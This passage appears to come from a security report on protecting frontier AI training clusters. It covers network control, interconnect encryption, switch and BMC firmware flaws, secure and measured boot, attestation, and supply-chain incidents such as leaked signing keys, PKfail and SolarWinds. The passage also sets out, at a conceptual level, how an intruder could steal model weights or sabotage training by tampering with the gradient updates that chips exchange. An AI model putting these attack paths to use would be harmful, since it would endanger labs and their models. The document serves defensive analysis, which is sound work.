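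Between UltraServers, the chips use Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), Amazon's own version of Ethernet. AWS buys plain switches built around Broadcom and Marvell chips and runs the network itself. EFA therefore gives the provider much the same powers as the Ethernet at Fairwater, though AWS has disclosed less about the software that manages it. Patel and colleagues also expected the Indiana campus to hold AWS's ordinary servers and some Nvidia clusters alongside Rainier. They wrote almost a year before Rainier was fully operational, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user. If they were right, however, configuration as well as separate buildings keeps Rainier's EFA network apart from its neighbours.

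### Which links are encrypted?

If the accelerators encrypted all the data they sent and only they held the keys, control of the network would be much less useful for theft. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists protection of weights among the uses of an encrypted interconnect. It adds that a lab could restrict a training run to chosen chips by giving only those chips the ability to decrypt its traffic.

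NVIDIA has introduced encryption for NVLink, which connects its GPUs, in stages. On Hopper chips, NVLink traffic is unencrypted even in the confidential mode that protects the rest of the server, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink in that mode for up to eight GPUs. Vera Rubin NVL72, Blackwell's successor, is the first product for which NVIDIA advertises NVLink encryption across a whole 72-GPU rack. OpenAI's GB300 racks use Blackwell-generation chips and have 72 GPUs each, so their NVLink traffic is probably unencrypted, though Microsoft has not said so.

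Encryption slows training more than inference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with confidential mode on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its speed. Training lost 10% to 13%, all because of encrypted communication between the GPUs. The study did not measure traffic between servers or test whether the protection works. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal inference performance, but the company's own results on a B300 server include losses of up to 7.5%.

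InfiniBand and RoCE don't encrypt data themselves, so the network cards or the lab's software must do it. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt traffic end to end at 800 gigabits per second on the new racks, the same speed as each GPU's connection in OpenAI's cluster. But SHARP needs the switches to read the numbers they add up, so a lab that encrypts its traffic end to end would have to give up SHARP, or let the switches decrypt the data and trust whoever runs them.

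For Rainier, Amazon has not said in its announcements whether it encrypts traffic over NeuronLink or EFA.

### Flaws in the management software

NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) monitors and configures InfiniBand networks. In August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in UFM's web interface, CVE-2026-24170, that could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) gives the severity as 8.8 out of 10. The attacker had to be on an adjacent network, which in a well-run cluster should mean the management network. It is unclear whether they also needed an account, because the description mentions an "authenticated user" but the severity score is for an attacker with no privileges. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* (2026) shows that the flaw is absent from version 6.24.1-5 and from long-term support versions 6.23.20-3, 6.19.15 and 6.15.17.

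Another UFM flaw from the same day let a user with few privileges inject code through the plug-in management interface. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24169* scores it at 8.0. A third flaw required administrator rights and scored 6.8, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24168* (2026). It adds less risk because a UFM administrator can already do a great deal of harm. Microsoft has not said whether OpenAI's cluster uses UFM.

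A flaw in NVOS, the operating system on NVIDIA's NVLink switches and newer InfiniBand switches, is more relevant to OpenAI's hardware because it affected the GB300 version. NIST's *CVE-2026-24185 Detail* (2026) explains that an administrator who had restricted logins to cryptographic keys could accidentally enable another login method. This was dangerous only if the operator had also kept the default password, which a competent cloud provider should have replaced. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026) scores the flaw at 7.1. NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.0.2.4438 for GB300 and 25.0.2.6077 for InfiniBand switches, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026).

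AhnLab also lists a high-severity flaw in Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for Ethernet switches. The software mishandled messages that neighbouring devices exchange about their links, which could let an attacker run code on the switch. Versions 5.16, 5.11.5 and 5.9.5 contain the fix. An earlier flaw in both NVOS and Cumulus Linux could let a user with few privileges gain more through the management interface. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026) rates it at 8.0.

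Most of these flaws would be of little use to an outsider on the internet, but they are more useful to an attacker who already has access to the management network, perhaps through a BMC, and wants to get from one server to the network that joins them all.

### Links between sites

A training run that spans Wisconsin and Georgia has to send its data over the private fibre between Microsoft's sites, which the company calls the AI WAN (wide-area network). This network also connects the Fairwater sites with older supercomputers. Microsoft said it had laid more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year.

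Routers at each site decide which traffic goes onto the long-distance fibre. Optical equipment turns the data into light, combines many signals on one fibre and amplifies them along the way. The routers and optical equipment also need management software, and several customers may share one router or fibre. Some of the equipment is outside the provider's guarded data centres, where a spy could try to tap the cable.

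Large providers commonly encrypt such links between one router and the next. This stops someone who taps the fibre from reading the data, but each router decrypts the data before passing it on, so an intruder in the router can still read it. Encrypting the data from server to server would prevent this. Microsoft does not say in its account of Fairwater which kind of encryption it uses, if any. The long-distance links probably also carry much less data than the networks inside a site, which makes it easier for an intruder to store what they copy.

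### Exposure to theft, sabotage and interruption

How far an intruder can reach depends on which network they compromise. An intruder in one NVLink fabric manager reaches a single rack, while one in a subnet manager may reach thousands of GPUs. If the provider uses the same systems everywhere to configure its Ethernet switches or long-distance routers, an intruder in those systems could reach several sites and many customers.

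Interruption is by far the easiest harm for whoever controls the network to cause. One bad routing table can stop a job that uses thousands of chips, though the lab would notice almost at once. Encryption doesn't help. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's confidential mode is not meant to prevent denial of service.

Sabotage is harder. On an unencrypted link, someone who controlled a switch might be able to alter the corrections that chips send each other. Crude changes would probably show up as a sudden drop in the model's quality. To plant a particular behaviour, the attacker would have to work out suitable false corrections and keep inserting them without disrupting the training run. NVIDIA's encrypted mode also protects against this tampering, because the receiver rejects any message altered in transit.

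To steal a model's weights through the network, an intruder must capture the right traffic, reassemble the weights and get them out of the data centre. A checkpoint in storage is an easier target. But the lab might never detect a patient thief on the network. It can measure how fast its jobs run, but copying traffic at a switch need not slow them down, and the lab normally can't inspect the switches' settings.

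The lab has more control over the network than over BMCs, since it can encrypt data before the data leaves its servers. It could also ask for a subnet manager that serves only its cluster, and for a live record of every change to partitions, routes and traffic copying. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has said that the lab renting its cluster has either of these.

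## How does a server check that its firmware is genuine?

An intruder in a BMC or a switch will often want to replace the firmware, because altered firmware survives a restart. Recent servers try to prevent this by checking firmware before they run it. These checks are strong against code that the manufacturer never approved, but much weaker against approved code that has a flaw. A lab that rents the server may see few of the results.

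### Hashes, signatures and a key that can't change

When a manufacturer finishes a firmware image, it computes the image's hash, a short number that a public formula derives from every bit of the file. A common formula, SHA-384, produces a 384-bit hash whether the file is a kilobyte or a gigabyte. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

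A hash doesn't show who made the file, since an attacker can hash a malicious image just as easily. The manufacturer therefore uses a secret signing key to turn the hash into a signature. It can give anyone the mathematically linked public key, which they can use to confirm that the signature fits the hash but not to make a new signature.

A server that receives the image computes the hash again and checks the signature against it. The public key used for this check must belong to the manufacturer, because an attacker who could replace it with their own could sign firmware that would pass. Manufacturers therefore fix the key, or a hash of it, in the chip, using either read-only memory or fuses, which are tiny links that a factory can permanently burn.

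On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the driver on the host sends the GPU a message with the firmware's location, its SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. An attacker who controlled the host could fill in all of these with matching values of their own, and their firmware would pass the check unless the GPU also compared the key with something it already held. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA fuses a key into each GPU and that the GPU runs only firmware NVIDIA has signed.

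### From power-on to the operating system

A server runs several programs before its operating system, and each one could tamper with the next. Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes how the company deals with this. Google places Titan, a small security chip, between a processor and the flash memory that stores the processor's start-up firmware.

1. When the power comes on, Titan holds the main processor in reset, so that it can't run anything.
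2. Titan starts from its own read-only memory, tests that memory for tampering, and checks the signature on its own firmware.
3. Titan reads the main processor's start-up firmware and checks that signature too. Until the check succeeds, the processor can't read the flash memory.
4. Titan releases the processor. The start-up firmware then loads the next program and can send Titan a hash of it.

Titan also checks the signature whenever someone tries to write new firmware to the flash memory, which stops a bad image before it is installed.

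A check like this would not necessarily have stopped NVIDIA's researchers, who disabled Secure Boot from a BMC by writing to the main board's flash memory. Secure Boot is switched on or off by a setting, and manufacturers can't sign every setting in advance because operators need to change them. A server has to protect its settings another way, for example by blocking the BMC from writing to the part of the flash memory that stores them.

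### Refusing code or recording it

Titan's signature checks are a form of secure boot: if the signature is wrong, the code doesn't run. Measured boot only keeps a record. Each program hashes the next one before starting it and adds the result to a record in a protected chip, often a standard one called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip never lets software overwrite the record. It combines the old value with the new hash instead:

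new record = hash(old record followed by hash of the next program)

Suppose the third program to start is malicious. The second program has already added the third program's hash to the record, and the malicious program can only add more entries. To hide this, it would have to find an entry that changes the record's current value to the expected one, which is about as hard as forging a hash.

Measured boot does not by itself stop a server with hostile firmware from starting normally. Its record helps only if someone checks it or makes something else depend on it. However, measured boot can distinguish between two genuine versions of the same firmware, while a plain signature check accepts both.

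Google uses the record to control which servers can work in its data centres. As Google (2024) explains, every machine needs a credential to communicate with the others, and the company stores it in encrypted form. Titan decrypts the credential only if the measurements match the software Google intended the machine to run. A machine that started any other software can't identify itself, so it receives no work until Google's systems repair it. Google can therefore treat a working credential as evidence of a correct start without anyone reading a report, but its customers have no part in the procedure.

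### Old firmware with a valid signature

A signature on firmware normally stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the code. An attacker can therefore install an old, genuine image and exploit a flaw that a later version fixed. In describing its Titanium security hardware, Google (2024) lists this attack among the threats from insiders and from outsiders who get into its systems.

Manufacturers usually guard against rollback to older, flawed firmware by signing a security version number along with the image. The chip stores the lowest number it will accept, in fuses or in another counter that can only go up. If the counter is at 7, the chip rejects an image numbered 6, even if its signature is valid. Manufacturers normally raise the number only when they fix a security flaw, so operators can still move back and forth between ordinary releases.

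Google ties each version of Titan's own firmware to an encryption key. Version 7 can obtain the keys for versions 1 to 7 but not for version 8. A simple way to do this is to make each key the hash of the next version's key. Firmware that receives key 7 can hash it to get key 6, hash that to get key 5, and so on, but it can't reverse the hash to get key 8. After fixing a serious flaw in Titan, Google encrypts each machine's new credential with the key for the fixed version. A chip that still runs the flawed version can start, but it can't decrypt the new credential.

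Rollback protection can stop an operator from undoing a faulty update. Version 1.6.0 of the firmware for NVIDIA's HGX Hopper servers, for example, had a fault that could make a GPU lose its connection to the host during start-up. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use NVIDIA's confidential mode that, once they install version 1.8.0, NVIDIA doesn't support returning to 1.7.1 or earlier. A provider with a hundred thousand servers therefore has good reason to test a release for weeks before making the change permanent, but attackers can still reinstall the old version until the provider raises the counter.

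### NIST's three duties

The main public guidelines on this come from NIST, the US standards agency. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), better known as SP 800-193, states that a server must protect its firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that still occur, and recover from them.

Signature checks on updates protect the firmware, and checks at start-up detect changes. Recovery requires a clean copy of the firmware that the attacker could not reach, and a component still sound enough to install it. Google says its latest boards can rebuild a whole machine from a single working Titan chip.

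Besides the main processor's firmware, the guidelines cover management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs, according to AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*. They also cover "critical data", which can include settings such as the Secure Boot switch. According to AMI, a platform is "Protected" if it meets the requirements for protection, "Recoverable" if it meets those for detection and recovery, and "Resilient" if it meets all of them.

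All three labels apply to a server's "critical devices", so what they cover depends on which devices the builder counts as critical. Server makers such as Supermicro advertise that they follow SP 800-193. A lab that sees this claim in a specification should ask whether it covers the accelerators and network cards or just the main board and the BMC.

### Outside the chip and inside it

Like Titan, Microsoft's Cerberus, announced in 2017, sits outside the processor it protects. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip* describes it as a microcontroller that intercepts the host's access to the flash memory where the host's firmware is stored. It keeps checking the firmware while the server runs. Microsoft meant it to defend against insiders with administrator rights or access to the hardware, as well as outside hackers.

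An external chip can protect processors from many manufacturers, and a cloud provider can design it without waiting for any of them. But Google warns that someone with physical access could bypass the check by tampering with the slow connection between the chip, the flash memory and the processor. A root of trust built into the processor is much harder to bypass this way, but the provider has to rely on what the processor's manufacturer built.

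NVIDIA uses both an external root of trust and one inside the GPU. According to a reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the external root of trust starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU's internal security processor. Read-only code in that processor then checks the same firmware again. The next checks happen entirely inside the GPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the security processor checks a small loader, which then checks the main management firmware. An intruder in the accelerator board's management controller would face these checks, which all depend on NVIDIA's keys. It is less clear how a Trainium chip checks its own firmware. Amazon's Nitro Security Chip checks the main board's start-up software, which is separate from the Trainium chip's firmware.

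Roots of trust are hard to operate together when every company builds its own. In 2022, Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA therefore founded Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that any manufacturer can build into a chip. Outsiders can inspect the design, which is rare for security hardware. The first version provided an identity and measurements. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) describes version 2.1, from October 2025, as a complete security subsystem of about 1.6 million logic gates that can also fetch clean firmware for recovery and require the owner's approval of code. This version also supports signatures meant to withstand quantum computers.

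Caliptra's design is published, but the evidence of its use in data centres is patchy. Bryankel, who works at Microsoft, writes of "broad adoption". According to the project's specification and CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the project, Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Axiado, which makes server control chips, offers version 1.0 as an option. NVIDIA helped to found the project, but the published start-up sequence for Hopper and Blackwell uses NVIDIA's own security processor.

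| Design | Position | Firmware it checks | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Titan | Outside the processor | Main processor, BMC or accelerator | In Google's data centres; first designed in 2014 |
| Microsoft Cerberus | Outside the processor | Main board, BMC and peripherals | Described as part of Azure; extent unclear |
| NVIDIA's external root of trust | Outside the chips it protects | BMC, main processor, switch chips, GPU security processor | In the firmware for GB300 racks |
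| NVIDIA's internal security processor | Inside the GPU | GPU firmware | In Hopper and Blackwell GPUs |
| Caliptra | Inside any chip whose maker adopts it | That chip's own firmware | One control chip offers it; commitments from Google, Microsoft and AMD |

Newer Azure servers may not use Cerberus as a separate chip. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* (2025) describes a control module whose BMC, called Hydra, has a built-in root of trust, and doesn't mention Cerberus. It also doesn't say which Azure servers have the module, so OpenAI's GB300 racks might use Hydra, NVIDIA's own parts or both.

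AMD's newest accelerators also have an internal root of trust. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* lists one for the MI455X but doesn't say whether it is Caliptra. AMD planned to start shipping racks of these chips at the end of September 2026, and executives from Anthropic and OpenAI joined its launch event to discuss deployments, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026).

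### How a device proves what it is running

All these designs can produce measurements, and a party outside the device, called the verifier, needs a safe way to request them. The industry's standard for this is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM).

The exchange relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or company. Each device has its own secret key, which should never leave it, and a certificate for the matching public key. The manufacturer signs that certificate, usually through one or two intermediate keys, forming a chain that ends at a root key the verifier already trusts.

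1. The verifier asks the device for its certificate chain and checks every signature up to the root.
2. It sends the device a challenge, a random number it has never used before, and asks for the measurements.
3. The device signs the measurements together with the random number and sends them back.
4. The verifier checks the signature. The random number proves that the answer is new, so an attacker can't replay a report that the device gave before the attack.
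5. The verifier compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash that the firmware's manufacturer expects.

By this point the verifier has established that a genuine device produced the report, that the report is recent, and whether the firmware matches. This all depends on the manufacturer having given the right keys to the right chips. To ensure this for its Titan chips, Google has machines insert each chip's identity in a locked room with four cameras and no people. It stores the public keys in a registry so that it can later recognise its own chips.

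NVIDIA publishes its reference values as files in a standard format called CoRIM. Its release notes for GB300 racks list a CoRIM file next to the firmware it describes. NVIDIA explains that the BMC on its NVLink switch trays sends the request to several external roots of trust, and each one reports on itself and on the component it protects.

### One unexpected hash

Suppose a verifier questions a switch tray with two identical switch chips and receives the following answers. (The hashes are invented, and shortened from 96 characters to four.)

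| Component | Reported hash | Reference value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | 3f9a | 3f9a | Match |
| Main processor's start-up firmware | 71c0 | 71c0 | Match |
| Switch chip A | e24b | e24b | Match |
| Switch chip B | 90d7 | e24b | Mismatch |

The certificates and signatures are valid and the random number matches, so the verifier can trust that chip B's root of trust measured 90d7. If a signature had failed, the verifier couldn't rely on the hashes and would have to treat the whole device as suspect.

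An innocent explanation is quite likely. NVIDIA gives one set of reference values for both switch chips because they should run the same firmware, but notes that the chips may differ briefly during an update. So the verifier should check again a few minutes later, and look for 90d7 among the reference values for other releases.

If 90d7 belongs to last year's release, chip B is running genuine but old firmware. An update may have failed, or someone may have restored the old version to exploit a flaw in it. The hash is the same in both cases, so the operator would need to check the update records. If 90d7 belongs to no known release, the chip may have a private build from NVIDIA, damaged flash memory or hostile code. If the chip also enforces secure boot, hostile code would mean that the attacker had bypassed the signature check or obtained a valid signature, and either would be a serious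 concern for machines well beyond this tray.

The operator would then take the tray out of service, save a copy of the firmware for investigators, install a clean version and repeat the test. The jobs on that rack would have to stop or move, which is expensive. A provider that sees many false alarms will be tempted to dismiss mismatches, especially if nobody outside the company receives the reports.

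### What can the lab verify itself?

The lab has its best chance of verifying firmware with the GPUs. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver in the customer's own virtual machine opens an SPDM session with the GPU and obtains a signed report before any work starts. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the provider check the hardware first and the customer check it again. The lab can send the report to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, or do the comparison itself using reference values from another NVIDIA service. Cyber Security News recommends requiring such a check before any workload runs.

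For the rest of the server, the evidence usually reaches the lab through the provider. NVIDIA's instructions show, for example, that its BlueField network processors provide attestation reports through the web interface of their own BMC, which requires a login. A lab without access to the management network can't request these reports itself.

The provider could forward the reports without the lab having to take them on trust. If the lab chooses the random number and checks the certificates itself, the provider can't alter a report without breaking the signature. The provider could refuse to send a report, but the lab would notice. It could also, in principle, send one from a clean server in another building, so the lab would need a list of the devices in its own cluster and some assurance that the list was right. These checks need the provider's cooperation but no new cryptography. Slides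 from Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, describe device measurements in confidential clouds as "tenant visible", which suggests that Caliptra's founders wanted something similar.

Whoever supplies the reference values has a lot of control over the result. NVIDIA supplies them for its own firmware. If a provider writes its own BMC software or orders a special build, the provider has to supply them, and a match would show only that the server is running what the provider says it should run. That is still useful to a lab worried about outside hackers, but of little use against a rogue employee at the provider who can change both the firmware and the reference values.

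Microsoft has two projects that could reduce this dependence. One is a ledger of approved firmware whose entries nobody can alter, which would make it harder to give one customer a special version without leaving a trace. The other is OCP SAFE, a programme it founded with Google and the Open Compute Project in 2023, in which independent reviewers examine a manufacturer's firmware and publish signed results. Microsoft plans to offer the ledger to Azure customers as a service, but the service would not necessarily show a customer every entry for the firmware on the servers it uses.

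Labs might also want to issue their own identities to the hardware, so that a server could prove it belonged to the lab's cluster without relying on the manufacturer's certificates. Support for this varies even among NVIDIA's products. Its external roots of trust accept only certificates that lead back to NVIDIA (NVIDIA, 2026), while BlueField-3 has spare slots for customers' certificates (NVIDIA, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*). CHIPS Alliance (2026) described a common method for operators and their tenants, which its developers hope to get into version 1.5 of SPDM. Until then, it works through each manufacturer's extensions to the protocol. Caliptra also lets a server's owner approve code, but this helps a lab less when it rents the server, because the owner is then the provider.

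### A signature identifies the signer

Even perfect attestation would not show the lab that its firmware is safe. The flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software that attackers exploited in 2025 was in AMI's genuine code, so a server with that firmware could have passed every signature check and reported the expected hash. A valid signature shows that the code was signed with a particular key and has not changed since, but not whether the programmers made a mistake or somebody stole the key.

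Measurements also describe the code as it was when the server loaded it. If an intruder exploits a flaw in a running BMC without changing the stored firmware, the next report will look normal. Restarting the BMC would remove the intruder from memory but would not fix the flaw. NVIDIA says that once its GPUs load their firmware, they block changes to it until the next reset, which reduces this risk for the GPUs.

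Reports also lack detail. According to CHIPS Alliance's programme for an October 2026 conference, manufacturers sign and measure BMC firmware as one large image containing many packages. If the hash changes, the verifier can't tell which package changed. Even if the hash matches, a lab without a list of the image's contents can't tell that it includes, say, a login program with a vulnerability published last week. One talk proposed measuring each package separately and recording the results in a public log.

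Attestation may be most useful to a lab for routine checks. When a manufacturer announces a flaw, the lab could find out within minutes which of its servers still have the affected version, without relying on the provider's word that it has patched them. It could also require a fresh report whenever a repaired or replacement server joins the cluster, and keep checkpoints off that server until the hashes match. The lab can already do much of this for GPUs in confidential mode, but it would have to negotiate for reports from BMCs, network cards and switches.

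## What happens if the firmware supply or its signing keys are compromised?

A server that checks firmware signatures still relies on the manufacturer, and on the other companies that write parts of the code, to keep flaws and intruders out. These companies supply the same firmware to many customers, so a mistake at one of them can affect a lab even if no other customer uses the lab's chips.

### From source code to the cluster

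In October 2026, details leaked of a serious flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which most manufacturers base their servers' start-up firmware. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in the code that starts a server over the network, which providers often use to prepare or reinstall servers. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), an attacker who can reach a server while it is starting this way can crash it. An attacker who also knows the server's firmware build might be able to run code before the operating system loads, even with Secure Boot on.

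The fix has to pass through several companies. EDK II's developers publish corrected source code, which firmware suppliers add to their products. ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026) names AMI, Insyde and Phoenix among the suppliers that use EDK II. Server makers adapt the supplier's version to each board, test it and sign it. The provider then tests the signed release and installs it. In early December, the corrected source code was available, but corrected firmware for most servers wasn't.

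A mistake spreads along the same path, and it reaches more customers the earlier it enters.

| Company or project | Its part in an update | Who one error can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared source project, such as EDK II | Writes code that others build on | Users of servers from most manufacturers |
| Component or firmware supplier, such as NVIDIA or AMI | Builds firmware for its own chips or for server makers | Users of that component at every provider |
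| Server maker | Adapts, tests and signs firmware for each board | Everyone who buys or rents that board |
| Provider | Approves the release and installs it | All its customers on that hardware |

Amazon designs the Trainium chips and Nitro cards and also runs the cloud, so fewer companies have to pass on a fix or guard a signing key for those parts. But there may also be no outside company that tests a release before it reaches Rainier. OpenAI's GB300 racks, by contrast, depend on at least NVIDIA and Microsoft.

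### How companies try to contain a bad release

A careful manufacturer doesn't let the programmers who write firmware sign it. It keeps the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key, and requires at least two people to approve each signature. These measures make the key much harder to steal, but they don't help if an intruder alters the code before the approvers see it, because the approvers will sign the altered version.

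The provider can require its own approval of new firmware in addition to the manufacturer's. Hardware such as Caliptra can require the owner's consent to new code, and a thief who had only the manufacturer's key then could not get forged firmware to run.

Providers also limit the damage by installing a release in stages, starting with a few servers and watching them for a while before moving on to larger groups. Suppose a faulty release disables one server in 1,000 at random. The chance of seeing at least one failure among *n* servers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 servers and 86% for 2,000. So a small first stage will catch a release that breaks everything but will probably miss a rarer fault. Hostile code can get through every stage if it does nothing until it recognises the lab's servers.

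If an update fails, a server can restart from a recovery image, a known-good copy of the firmware stored in memory that the main firmware can't change. This copy is usually older, so it may still have the flaw the update was supposed to fix, and rollback protection may therefore reject it. The manufacturer has to update the recovery image too, preferably after the new release has run for some time without trouble.

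### A flawed check at Supermicro

In January 2025 Supermicro disclosed CVE-2024-10237, a flaw in how its BMCs checked firmware updates. Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA found the flaw, which affected about 100 board models. A BMC used a list inside the update to determine which parts the signature covered, so it could verify a genuine Supermicro signature and still install code that Supermicro had never signed. An attacker needed administrator rights on the BMC, but could then take control of both the BMC and the host and keep that control after a restart.

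Supermicro's fix was incomplete. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the firmware security company Binarly bypassed it through a flaw now known as CVE-2025-7937. Binarly also found CVE-2025-6198, a similar flaw in the firmware of other boards, and used it to get past the BMC's root of trust. On the board Binarly tested, the root of trust checked only the BMC's boot loader at start-up, not the rest of its operating system. Supermicro rated both flaws 7.2 out of 10 for severity and released new firmware.

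Binarly got round those fixes as well, and Supermicro patched the firmware again in January 2026. This time Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concluded that the fixes worked. (One of the later flaws is CVE-2025-12006. Supermicro also printed that number, probably by mistake, in a notice about an unrelated flaw that let administrators run commands on the BMC, which the GPU cloud provider CoreWeave had found.)

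An operator who installed every patch promptly was still vulnerable for about a year. Supermicro also warned that some boards might need to install a transitional version before the fixed one. The company knew of no malicious use of these flaws.

Ivanov was still concerned that Supermicro had not replaced its signing key, so the old, flawed images still carry valid signatures and only other checks keep them out. Another concern was that, on one board, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full rights might be able to disable it.

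Google's security team found a similar problem in AMD processors, including EPYC server chips. The processors used an example key from a NIST publication to check updates to their microcode, the lowest level of a processor's instructions. This let the team forge updates that the processors accepted. AMD fixed the problem with new microcode.

### Exposed keys: MSI and PKfail

An attacker who has the signing key can get malicious firmware past even a perfect signature check. In April 2023 a ransomware group broke into MSI, which makes computers and motherboards, and later published a 1.5-terabyte archive that contained private keys. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that four of the keys were for Boot Guard, Intel's hardware check on start-up firmware, and affected 116 MSI devices. Binarly had earlier put the number of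 devices at 166. Another 27 keys signed the firmware images of 57 products.

Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and found no sign that the intruders had planted malicious code in it. Someone with a leaked key would also need a way to write to a machine's flash memory. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, lists physical access and a privileged update mechanism as possible ways to do this. In a server, the BMC could provide such a mechanism.

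A leaked Boot Guard key can affect products from more than one manufacturer. Intel told ServeTheHome (*Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023) that each system manufacturer generates its own keys, which should confine a leak to that manufacturer. But five keys that leaked in 2022, along with Lenovo firmware code, were also found in Supermicro and Intel products.

MSI could sign new releases with new keys, but it couldn't make existing machines stop trusting the Boot Guard keys, because each machine holds a hash of the permitted key in fuses. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025.

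PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024, involved the Platform Key, a master key that controls Secure Boot's settings and that manufacturers can replace. AMI and other firmware suppliers included test keys in the code they gave manufacturers, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and expected manufacturers to substitute their own, but many didn't. About 10% of the firmware in Binarly's collection had a test key. The private half of one had leaked, so anyone who found it could defeat Secure Boot on machines that used that key.

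Binarly then let the public submit firmware for testing. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that by September, 791 of 10,095 images, or 7.8%, contained untrusted keys. The affected images came from servers, medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. This rate is close to Binarly's first estimate, but the images aren't a fair sample of all computers because people who upload firmware may already suspect a problem. The leaked key was the most common test key, appearing in 230 images.

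Manufacturers issued new firmware, and CERT/CC pointed users to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test keys. By May 2025, Binarly had found no affected devices among that year's new releases.

Binarly and Supermicro still disagree about a similar key. Binarly found that some Supermicro BMCs accepted boot loaders signed with a test key. Supermicro replied that the test key had not leaked and was protected about as well as its production keys. Binarly doubted this, partly because the production key's certificate suggested that Supermicro kept that key in a hardware security module. A lab can't settle such a dispute from outside, though the "DO NOT TRUST" label is a reason for concern.

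Using more keys would limit the damage from each leak. Lenovo used 154 different Platform Keys between 2021 and 2024, while Acer used six. With six keys, Acer has less to guard, but one leak would affect a large share of its machines. Ideally, the manufacturer would have a signing key that it uses only for a frontier lab's cluster. The manufacturer would then have to prepare separate chips and releases, and might lose the key through poor record-keeping.

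### SolarWinds: hostile code with a genuine signature

The best-documented compromise of a build before signing involved ordinary software, not firmware, but it broke the same trust in the vendor's signature. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the system that built Orion from its source code and added a backdoor to the finished program. SolarWinds' programmers saw nothing wrong in the source code. The company signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update between March and June 2020.

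SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the update. The intruders exploited far fewer of them, and the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The hostile code could stay dormant for up to two weeks, longer than many trial periods. The security company FireEye discovered it only in December, while investigating a break-in on its own network.

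SolarWinds released clean versions and replaced its signing certificate. It also began building each release in several separate environments and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to alter every build in the same way to avoid detection. Manufacturers can do this with firmware if the same source code always produces an identical file.

An attack through the manufacturer's build system is more dangerous to a lab than a stolen key, because the provider itself installs the hostile firmware on every server, and any attestation report then matches the manufacturer's reference values. But it probably takes more skill than stealing a key file, since the attacker has to get into the build system and stay hidden there.

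### How fast should a provider update?

If the provider updates firmware slowly, attackers have longer to exploit published flaws, but faster updates let a bad release reach more servers before anyone notices. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world all at once instead of in stages. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed.

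AI is making slow updates more dangerous. Google's Gemini-based review system found the EDK II flaw in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently from the source code in early September. Human reviewers had missed it for 18 years, since April 2008. By early December, exploit code was in public repositories, although nobody had reported a real attack.

Moore's 123 confirmed BMC flaws are further evidence that AI helps researchers find firmware bugs. It is less clear whether manufacturers now fix them at a higher rate. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reported that Intel and AMD published over 50 notices in November, covering more than 200 flaws, and that some fixes were still pending or unavailable. One month can't show a trend, and the total doesn't separate flaws that AI found from the rest. If AI finds flaws faster than manufacturers can test fixes, known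 flaws will stay unpatched for longer.

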